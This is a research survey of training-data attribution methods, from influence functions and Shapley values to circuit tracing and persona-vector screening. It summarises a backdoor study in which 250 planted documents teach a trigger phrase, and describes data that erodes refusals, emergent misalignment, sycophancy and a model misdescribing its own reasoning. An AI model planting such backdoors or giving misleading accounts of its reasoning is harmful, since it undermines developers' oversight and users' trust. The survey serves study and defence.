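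Influence functions are a limiting case of unrolling. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if training runs long enough, with shrinking steps, and settles into a local minimum, the unrolling recursion converges to the influence formula plus a term in the flat directions of the loss. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90%. The proof doesn't assume that the loss has a single lowest point, which helps explain why the formula works at all in neural networks. But it does assume that training settles, and large language models rarely train for long enough.

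Most trajectory methods also assume plain gradient steps, while developers generally use AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the recursion for AdamW and compares both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step and replaying the rest of the run. The AdamW version raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the smallest step size tested. For a 1-billion-weight Llama model, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the smallest step size, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the largest.

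Errors grow with the size of the training steps and the number of steps remaining, so documents used early in a long pretraining run should be the hardest to trace this way.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly for a given training run. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the model's output depends only on how much each document counts in training. The recursion above follows one document's effect on all the weights, whereas MAGIC works backwards from one output through every training step, which gives each document's effect on that output, all at once.

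*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC as near-perfect at predicting what happens when training data is removed. But MAGIC needs another pass through the whole training run for every new query. The paper tries to avoid this by recovering the scores for many queries together.

The exact scores also apply to only one training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that a ranking may not carry over to a model trained with another seed. Scores for a single run may be what someone asking about a particular released model needs, since nobody uses the average of thousands of hypothetical models. But a document's credit could then depend partly on which random seed was used.

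### Sampling nearby models

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the curvature matrix. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, use many slightly different versions of the trained model instead of one. They make small random changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the training loss low, and record the losses on the document and the query each time. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document gets a high score.

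In a simple case, the sampling method gives the same answer as the influence formula. Near a minimum with curvature *H*, the sampled weights spread out in proportion to *H*⁻¹, widely in flat directions and narrowly in steep ones. For small changes in the weights, each loss varies in proportion to its gradient. The covariance of the two losses is then proportional to the product of the two gradients with *H*⁻¹ between them, which is the influence formula. The sampling method also works where *H* has no inverse, and it accounts for bends in the loss that the formula treats as straight. Most of its compute goes into calculating the loss on every document for many versions of the model. Kreer and colleagues report that it scales to models of about 3 billion weights and to 50 million tokens of data, and that choosing the sampler's settings is still an open problem.

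### Nudging the model on its own output

The influence formula gives the same score if the document and the query are swapped. One can therefore train the model a little on its own output and see which documents it then predicts differently. DABGO, the method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), uses ten gradient steps to make one copy of the model more likely to produce the output, and makes another copy less likely to produce it. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. DABGO doesn't need gradients for the training passages, but it must compute two losses for every passage for each new output it traces.

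Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and one on 2 million tokens of old books. To compare methods, they took one gradient step on the passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text rose or fell. The table gives the average size of this change for the top ten passages, as a percentage of the original probability.

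| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 77.7 | 355.1 |

DABGO's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the test closely resembles the method. Both involve a few gradient steps on a finished model. The test also counts changes in either direction, so a method can score well by choosing passages that would make the text less likely. A retraining check supports the ranking, but it covered only four texts from the smaller model. When the researchers removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained, the loss on the generated text was highest after removing DABGO's choices.

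Berdoz and colleagues found that TrackStar did no better than chance on Wikipedia, although they left out the correction based on the queries. Chang and colleagues, who introduced TrackStar, found that it outperformed BM25 on a similar measure. The two studies used different models, data and kinds of query, so a method's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

### Do the methods agree?

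In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods, which were based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding networks or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents per model.

Gradient and embedding rankings were almost unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Among methods that used different kinds, only the pairing of word matching and embeddings exceeded 65%.

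Even closely related methods could rank the full set of documents very differently. Adding curvature to a gradient method left the order of many pairs unchanged, but the rankings of all the documents with and without it were almost uncorrelated. Disagreement does not show which method is wrong, and the study had no retraining results to check them against. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone could exploit the disagreement by choosing the method that supports the claim they want to make.

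### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

If influence scores identify the causes of a behaviour, changing the highest-ranked examples should change the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on models' tendency to decline questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They selected the 2.5% ranked as encouraging the behaviour most and the 2.5% ranked as discouraging it most, then retrained the models after deleting each group or doubling its weight in training.

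The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Giving the examples more or less weight did not produce a steady trend either. Luo and colleagues instead got clearer results when they kept the questions but rewrote the answers. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the model decline more often, and rewriting them as attempts to respond made it decline less often. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

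Refusal of harmful requests followed a similar pattern. A 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which tests this. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped refusal most lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting those that supposedly harmed it most had the same effect, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten in the same way.

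These scores evidently found examples where rewriting the answer would have a large effect. That helps in changing a model, but it is not evidence that the original answers caused the behaviour, because rewriting adds something that was never in the training data. Deletion is the better test of cause, and the scores failed it here. They did better in Yu and colleagues' removal test, perhaps because a fact can depend on fairly few documents, while a model may learn when to refuse from thousands of examples.

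## Does every output have a source to find?

Deleting the top-ranked examples can fail to change a model even if the ranking is right, because the remaining examples may teach it the same thing. Suppose only two documents in a training set say that a village bridge opened in 1911, and training on either one is enough for the model to give the year. The model will still give the year if one document is removed, but not if both are. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because it has more than one sufficient cause and no single one is necessary.

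Score the model 1 if it gives the year and 0 if it doesn't. Each document then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although the two together have an effect of 1. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides up the whole effect. It adds the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes when it arrives:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

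Here *v(S)* is the score of a model trained on the set *S*, and *P* is the set of documents that come before document *i* in the order π. Whichever document about the bridge comes first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

Shapley values always add up to the total effect. With ten interchangeable documents, each gets 0.1, whereas its datamodel coefficient would be only about 0.002. The Shapley value also divides the credit between documents R and S, both of which a unit needed to produce its output of 0.2. Whichever document is added second contributes the whole 0.2, so each gets 0.1.

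Shapley shares divide credit among documents, and a positive share does not mean that the model needed the document. The shares also depend on copying. If other websites copy one of the two bridge documents eight times, the uncopied document's share falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because there are now ten interchangeable documents. Calculating the shares exactly requires training a model on every subset of the documents, which means more than a billion models for just 30 documents.

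### Removing an image without retraining

Dai and Gifford investigated how often an image generated by a diffusion model, the most common type of image generator, has no single necessary source. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, using a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy picture. Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. Researchers who record all this noise can run a changed model on the same noise and compare the new picture with the original.

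Training a new model without each image in turn would take too much compute, so Dai and Gifford built generators that combine several diffusion models, each trained on its own selection of the images. At every step, the generator averages the models' predictions. To remove an image, the researchers switch off every model trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest.

The selections have to ensure that removing one image doesn't also remove others. With four parts, for example, six images can each go to a different pair. If image A went to parts 1 and 2, switching those off leaves parts 3 and 4. Every other image went to at least one of these, because only A went to both 1 and 2. The same argument works for any number of parts, as long as every image goes to the same number of them and no two images go to the same set.

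Four parts allow six possible sets, enough for six images, and 22 parts allow 705,432. Each extra part nearly doubles the number of sets, so the number of parts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. In an earlier version of the study, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), most generators had 22 parts and the rest had 24, and each part was trained on about half of the images.

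This removes the image's influence exactly, but it also switches off about half of the generator. Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, had tried a seven-part generator on handwritten digits. When they removed all training images of the digit in a generated picture, the picture changed to a different digit 93% of the time. But it also changed 43% of the time when they removed some other digit's images, and they could not tell how much of this came from having fewer parts. The disturbance from switching off parts makes an image look more influential than it is, so it can't easily explain why removals have little effect.

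### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford measure how far a generated picture *y* depends on any one piece of training data by its counterfactual radius:

$$r(y)=\max_i\, d\big(y,\,y_{-i}\big)$$

The picture *y*₋ᵢ is what the generator produces from the same noise without unit *i*, and *d* measures the difference between two pictures. A unit can be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. If the radius is small, removing any one unit leaves the picture almost unchanged.

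They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and paintings. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. It roughly followed an inverse power law, in which each doubling of the training set divides the radius by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, training-set size accounted for 85% of the variation in radius (R² = 0.85) when they compared pixels, and 59% (R² = 0.59) when they compared the pictures' content using an embedding network.

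The radius fell as training sets grew from 256 to 8,192 images, even when the share of images removed stayed constant. Dai and Gifford tested this by dividing sets of digit images into 96 groups and removing a whole group at a time. The shrinkage therefore isn't due only to one image being a smaller share of a larger set. The radius also fell when every image appeared equally often in training, and in generators that follow text prompts.

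They also checked the result with ordinary retraining. For sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, they trained one model on the full set and one more for each image, with that image left out, making 1,282 models in total. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is the most direct evidence that decay doesn't depend on the unusual design, but it covers only simple pictures and very small training sets.

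The same decline appeared when the unit was a person or an artist. The evidence on artists is thinner because it compares only two generators trained on different collections, one of 1,336 artworks and the other of 50,000. According to the earlier version of the study, the larger collection included 2,108 artists, with an average of about 24 pictures each. Removing an artist who made thousands of the training images might have a much larger effect.

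In a few cases, no removal changed the output. Dai and Gifford trained a generator on digits with only black or white pixels, so that two pictures could match exactly. For 14 of its 3,731 pictures, every version they generated with a unit removed was identical to the original.

### When the closest match is not the cause

People often judge where a generated picture came from by looking for the most similar training image. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the closest image, along with the rest of its unit, and generating the picture again. If the removed image was still the closest match to the new picture, they counted the match as false, since the generator had produced the resemblance without that image.

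The closest match can also change for unrelated reasons, such as the loss of some parts. The researchers therefore calculated the false attribution rate by dividing the share of matches that survived this removal by the share that survived the removal of a random unit. If the shares were 60% and 80%, the rate would be 75%.

The rate generally rose with the size of the training set. One picture from the generator trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training set changed the generated picture considerably. A picture from the generator trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but it hardly changed when the researchers removed all of Jones's works.

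Calling such a match "false" can be misleading if several sources are interchangeable. Without one of the two documents about the bridge, the model still gives the year 1911, and a search would still match its answer to the missing document. By this test neither document is a source, although the model learned the fact only from them. The test shows that Jones's works were not necessary, but they may still have contributed.

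### Different training sets, the same picture

Other studies suggest that replacing many training images at once with similar ones can leave a model's picture almost unchanged. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two models on sets of celebrity photographs with no images in common. When each set had 100 images or fewer, the models produced near-copies of their own training images. With 100,000 images each, the two models drew nearly the same face from the same noise, and that face didn't closely resemble any image in either set.

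This result depends on the shared noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026), pictures made with the same injected noise had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, even across models with different training sets. With different injected noise, the similarity was 0.02. The noise determines which of many possible pictures a model makes, so Dai and Gifford had to hold it fixed to isolate the effect of removing an image. A small radius means that the same noise still produces nearly the same picture, but the training data as a whole may still have a large influence on what the model can draw.

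Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, attribute much of the agreement between models trained on separate sets of images to statistics that the sets share. They trained models on two sets of 30,000 faces. A simple formula using only the average image and how pixels vary together predicted much of what the models generated. When they split the images so that these statistics differed, the models' outputs were much less alike. This suggests that removing a large group of similar images could change the output even if removing any one of them would not.

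The agreement also has limits at finer scales. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that models trained on separate sets of faces give different results when they clean up slightly noisy pictures. Generators add fine detail when little noise remains, so a particular training image might still affect some details of a picture whose overall composition does not depend on that image.

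### How far the findings extend

Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than Dai and Gifford used. If the power law holds at that scale, single images should matter even less in those models. But they did not test any commercial model, so Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* goes too far in applying the result directly to tools such as Midjourney.

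A low average radius also allows exceptions. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which image generators trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training images, though only about once in a million attempts. Dai and Gifford's own results do not rule out finding the source of such a near-copy.

It also doesn't rule out attribution to large groups. An artistic style may depend on thousands of images by many people, none of whom is necessary. *GUDA* presents a way to estimate how a picture depends on a group such as a style or a type of object. The method briefly trains the finished model further to approximate a model that never trained on the group. Dai and Gifford accept that attribution to groups can be useful, but doubt that refining such methods will make them work for single images, people or artists.

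Dai and Gifford have not tested language models either, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether the same decay occurs in them. Dai and Gifford expect it may, because they attribute the decay to redundancy in the training data rather than to the type of model.

Retraining experiments have found redundancy in text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and found 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete exactly. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of the passages.

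Many of these passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, only about 1% of the passages survived. Most of them therefore depended on a group of similar, identifiable training texts rather than on one document. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, reports that software licences and other boilerplate, which appear in many slightly different versions, were especially common among the memorized text.

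### When 250 documents are enough

A small number of documents can still have a large effect on a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more ordinary text, and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

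The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, yet the effect was no weaker. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference when the number of poisoned ones stayed the same.

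A likely reason is that the ordinary text didn't contain the trigger phrase, so more of it wouldn't show the model the phrase with a different continuation.

This result is compatible with attribution decay because the two studies remove different things. If 250 documents are enough, the leave-one-out effect of each would probably be near zero. But removing everything the attacker wrote would remove the behaviour, so the attacker is a traceable source even if no single document is necessary.

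Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to simple, low-stakes ones. The researchers did not test whether the effect survives the safety training that developers give a finished chatbot. In another of their experiments, a planted habit of switching from English to German gradually weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

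Broader changes seem to depend more on the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training data and found that the damage to the model's ability to predict clean text grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied planted preferences between well-known brands and found that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning.

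### Common and rare content

Suppose a model learns a fact only if at least three training documents state it. If exactly three do, removing any one makes the model lose the fact, so each has a large leave-one-out effect. If 300 do, removing one has no effect, and making the model lose the fact would require removing 298. Real learning is more gradual, but redundancy should still reduce the effect of removing any one document.

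If developers collect ten times as much text from the web, the common fact may appear in 3,000 documents, while a fact that only one author has written about may still appear in three. The common fact would then be even harder to attribute to a single document, but the rare fact would still depend on the same three. Attribution decay should therefore be strongest for content that becomes more redundant as the collection grows, such as the general appearance of a face, and weaker for an invented name or an unusual trigger phrase.

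Ruis and colleagues found that single documents influence mathematical solutions less than factual answers. This result fits the prediction but doesn't test it directly.

Rare content can become redundant if people copy it. If 100 websites reproduce a photograph, someone tracing an output to it would need to group the copies before measuring their influence.

Developers often delete duplicate data before training, which generally reduces memorization. Dai and Gifford suggest, but have not tested, that this may also make outputs easier to attribute because fewer duplicates would remain.

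## What do interpretability tools trace, and can it be tied to training documents?

When 3,000 documents state the same fact, an answer that repeats it may have no single source, but the model still computes that answer in some definite way. Mechanistic interpretability tools look for the internal steps of this computation, from prompt to output. They don't use the training documents, so they cannot identify a source by themselves. In 2026, two research groups combined these tools with influence functions, which can identify a source.

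### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight in the sum is its coefficient. The calculation has three steps:

$$p=W(x-b)+c,\qquad z=\text{select}(p),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

The encoder, made up of *W*, *b* and *c*, gives every feature a score. A selection rule then sets most of the scores to zero, and the rest become the coefficients *z*. One common rule, TopK, keeps the *k* largest positive scores. The sum of the directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its coefficient, approximates the original activations.

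Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If *b* and *c* are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third feature. Its coefficient of 5 gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one feature describes activity that was spread over both neurons.

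Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the approximations as accurate as possible for many different texts. The limit on active features pushes training towards directions that are useful on their own. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they label the features afterwards, mainly by reading passages in which each one is active.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million weights. The autoencoders select 16 of 32,768 features for each token. In the two layers Li examined most closely, they left 12.5% and 14.8% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

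The features do not always match the concepts a person would choose. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single feature was active for all twelve, although many features promoted the word in particular contexts. Larger dictionaries split the concept into even narrower features.

### From features to a graph

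An attribution graph links features from the prompt to the output. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict each MLP block's output from its input. Its features therefore represent steps of the computation. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token.

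The transcoder is imperfect, so the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever it gets wrong on the prompt they are studying. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. With these adjustments the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, and the links between features become simple to calculate:

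$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here *aₛ* is the activation of the source feature and *w* is the strength of its connection to feature *t*. A source with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to the total, *hₜ*. Feature *t* becomes active only if *hₜ* exceeds a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program removes the parts that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the remaining nodes account for about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

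### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, the graph shows several parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activating a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The answer 95 fits both the estimate and the last digit.

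The feature for the pair works like one entry in a memorized addition table. The model needs such entries because a feature cannot detect a sum in one step. Before the threshold, its input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second. Writing this input as *h*(*a*, *b*), it follows that

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

If the threshold is zero and a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

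A graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They reversed the activations of one group of features at a time and recorded what changed. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the size path but didn't change the last digit.

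These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence for exactly what each feature means. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest an answer ending in 2, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the digits.

### What the graph leaves out

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a graph, this missing part appears as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph can't trace them further back. In a sample graph from a smaller 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features, and the rest came from error nodes. The problem was much worse when someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had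 triggered the refusal.

Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also don't explain why the model attends to particular words. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise failed to show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

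The interventions are also an incomplete check. The same disturbance had similar effects in the original model and the substitute one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Some agreement is also automatic, because the usual procedure blocks indirect effects in the layers where the researchers intervene. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

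### Progress since the first graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models, and other groups have since extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions about pictures. Tracing a simple question takes about 20 minutes on one H100 processor. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to image generators, but each graph explains only one feature at one noise-removal step, which is far less than a whole picture.

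Other work tries to avoid the transcoder's errors by tracing the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form when the researchers held the other neurons at their average values. They also repeated the test that led from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by adjusting them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling that researchers had done by hand.

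Li found that standard graphs built from TopK autoencoders can mispredict the effect of an intervention because they keep the original selection of features. In the two-neuron example, suppose an intervention in an earlier layer lowers the third feature's score from 5 to 3.9. The second feature, with a score of 4, now has the highest score, so its coefficient jumps from 0 to 4 and the third's drops to 0. A standard graph would predict a small fall in the third coefficient and no change in the second.

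Such switches are common. In five public pairs of autoencoders, removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. Li therefore proposed a "margin graph", which predicts the new scores and then selects the features again. For one pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would score 1. But the new graph was worse at predicting how the intervention would affect the model's choice of verb. Li tested only small models, with up to 160 million weights.

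### Recall, calculation and guesswork

A graph can suggest what kind of source to look for. When the 18-layer model names basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, features for Jordan lead to features for basketball, while a parallel path from "plays" and "sport" promotes sports in general. This looks like recall, so it makes sense to search for documents that connect Jordan with basketball. The answer 95, by contrast, came from a calculation, so a page containing "36+59=95" need not have contributed to it. Ruis and colleagues similarly found that documents containing the answer to a mathematical problem were almost never among the most influential.

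The text alone does not always show whether a model copied an answer or computed it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a list of scientific references in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to predict the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, would match the real citation wherever it appears, so a text search would suggest copying. But the graph contained the same feature for adding 6 and 9 as in the arithmetic problem, along with features for journals founded around 1960. The model was apparently adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the addition feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

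An output may also be a guess. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. By default, a group of features pushes the model to say that it cannot answer, and features for familiar names suppress that group. Karpathy's name activated some of these "known answer" features, although the model apparently lacked information about a suitable paper. When researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A false claim produced this way need not appear in any training document.

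A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is not a reliable substitute for a graph. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one.

These tools do not identify training documents. The passages that researchers display beside a feature only show where it is active. They come from public text collections and may not have been in the model's training data. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in astronomical tables, a table of business costs and academic references. All these kinds of text might have helped to train the feature, but the graph cannot show how much each contributed.

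### Computing influence on a concept

Influence functions can make that connection. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction *v*, which may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder or a linear probe, a direction that separates activations with the concept from those without it. The strength of the concept on a test prompt is the dot product of *v* with the activations, *f*ᵥ = *v* · *a*. Written so that a positive score means the training example *z* strengthens the concept, its influence is

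$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where *x*′ is the test prompt. The curvature *H* and the training gradient are the same as in the ordinary formula. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, whereas the aim here is to find examples that raise *f*ᵥ.

This change matters when someone wants to trace a general tendency, because any one output also contains incidental details. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset that included extreme opinions, then asked it how to get revenge. Its violent reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to summarize the training examples that each method ranked highly. The leading features included legal terms, tax relief and food for ordinary influence functions, and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime for Concept Influence with an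 "evil" direction.

The main experiment used four fine-tuning datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. Training on such data can cause emergent misalignment, where the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. Another language model then scored the results for "evil" or for sycophancy, which is excessive flattery and agreement.

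Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait, and Concept Influence did this better than ordinary influence functions for every dataset and both traits. Training on only the most influential examples strengthened the trait. According to a summary by Kowal and colleagues, training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the most influential 10–20% produced a score of about 10.

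These deletions had much clearer effects than those of Luo and colleagues, who removed examples that seemed to affect refusals. But the task was probably easier, because half of each dataset was deliberately bad examples. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, so the choice of query greatly affected the ranking.

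### Persona vectors and faster screening

Concept Influence still needs a gradient for every training example, which makes it as slow as the method it modifies. Kowal and colleagues show that two much simpler methods are rough approximations of it. If *H* is replaced by the identity matrix, the formula becomes

$$I_v(z)\approx -v^{\top}M\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on the training example. The matrix *M* describes how a change learned from that example carries over to the test prompt. Setting *M* to the identity as well amounts to assuming that it carries over unchanged. The remaining gradient roughly reflects the difference between how the model would answer and how the training example answers, which gives

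$$I_v(z)\approx v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

up to a constant factor. Here *y* is the answer in the training example and *y*′ is the answer the model already gives to the same prompt *x*.

This is the Projection Difference, which Anthropic researchers and their collaborators had proposed in 2025 as a use for persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. The Projection Difference flags examples whose answers lie further along that direction than the model's own answers. Developers can calculate it before fine-tuning to screen data for traits the data might instil.

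Suppose a training answer measures 3 along the "evil" direction. If the model's own answer measures 1, the difference is 2, and the example is likely to push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer also measures 3, the difference is zero, and the example teaches little that is new. A simpler version, Vector Filter, measures only the training answer, so it gives the example a score of 3 in both cases. It is faster because the model does not have to answer every training prompt. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time spent estimating the curvature.

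| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1.0 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |

Both simpler methods outperformed ordinary influence functions when the training examples resembled the situations in which the trait would appear, as with extreme opinions and the "evil" trait. They did much worse under distribution shift, when the training examples were very different from those situations. For example, training on faulty mathematics can make a model more evil even though nothing in the data looks evil. On that dataset, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the Projection Difference was less reliable than gradient-based methods. Treating *M* as the identity may be part of the reason, since a change learned from a mathematics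 problem is unlikely to carry over unchanged to a question about revenge.

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter did best. A model fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest also scored 67 for following instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. The data was evidently close enough to the trait for the simplest method to work. However, all these evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

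*DataShield* (2026) screens apparently harmless fine-tuning data in a similar way, using a direction for compliance with requests. To save time, it uses the activation at the end of the prompt instead of the model's own answer. Fine-tuning two open models on the 1,000 examples it rated riskiest made them much easier to trick into harmful responses, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 it rated safest preserved their safety.

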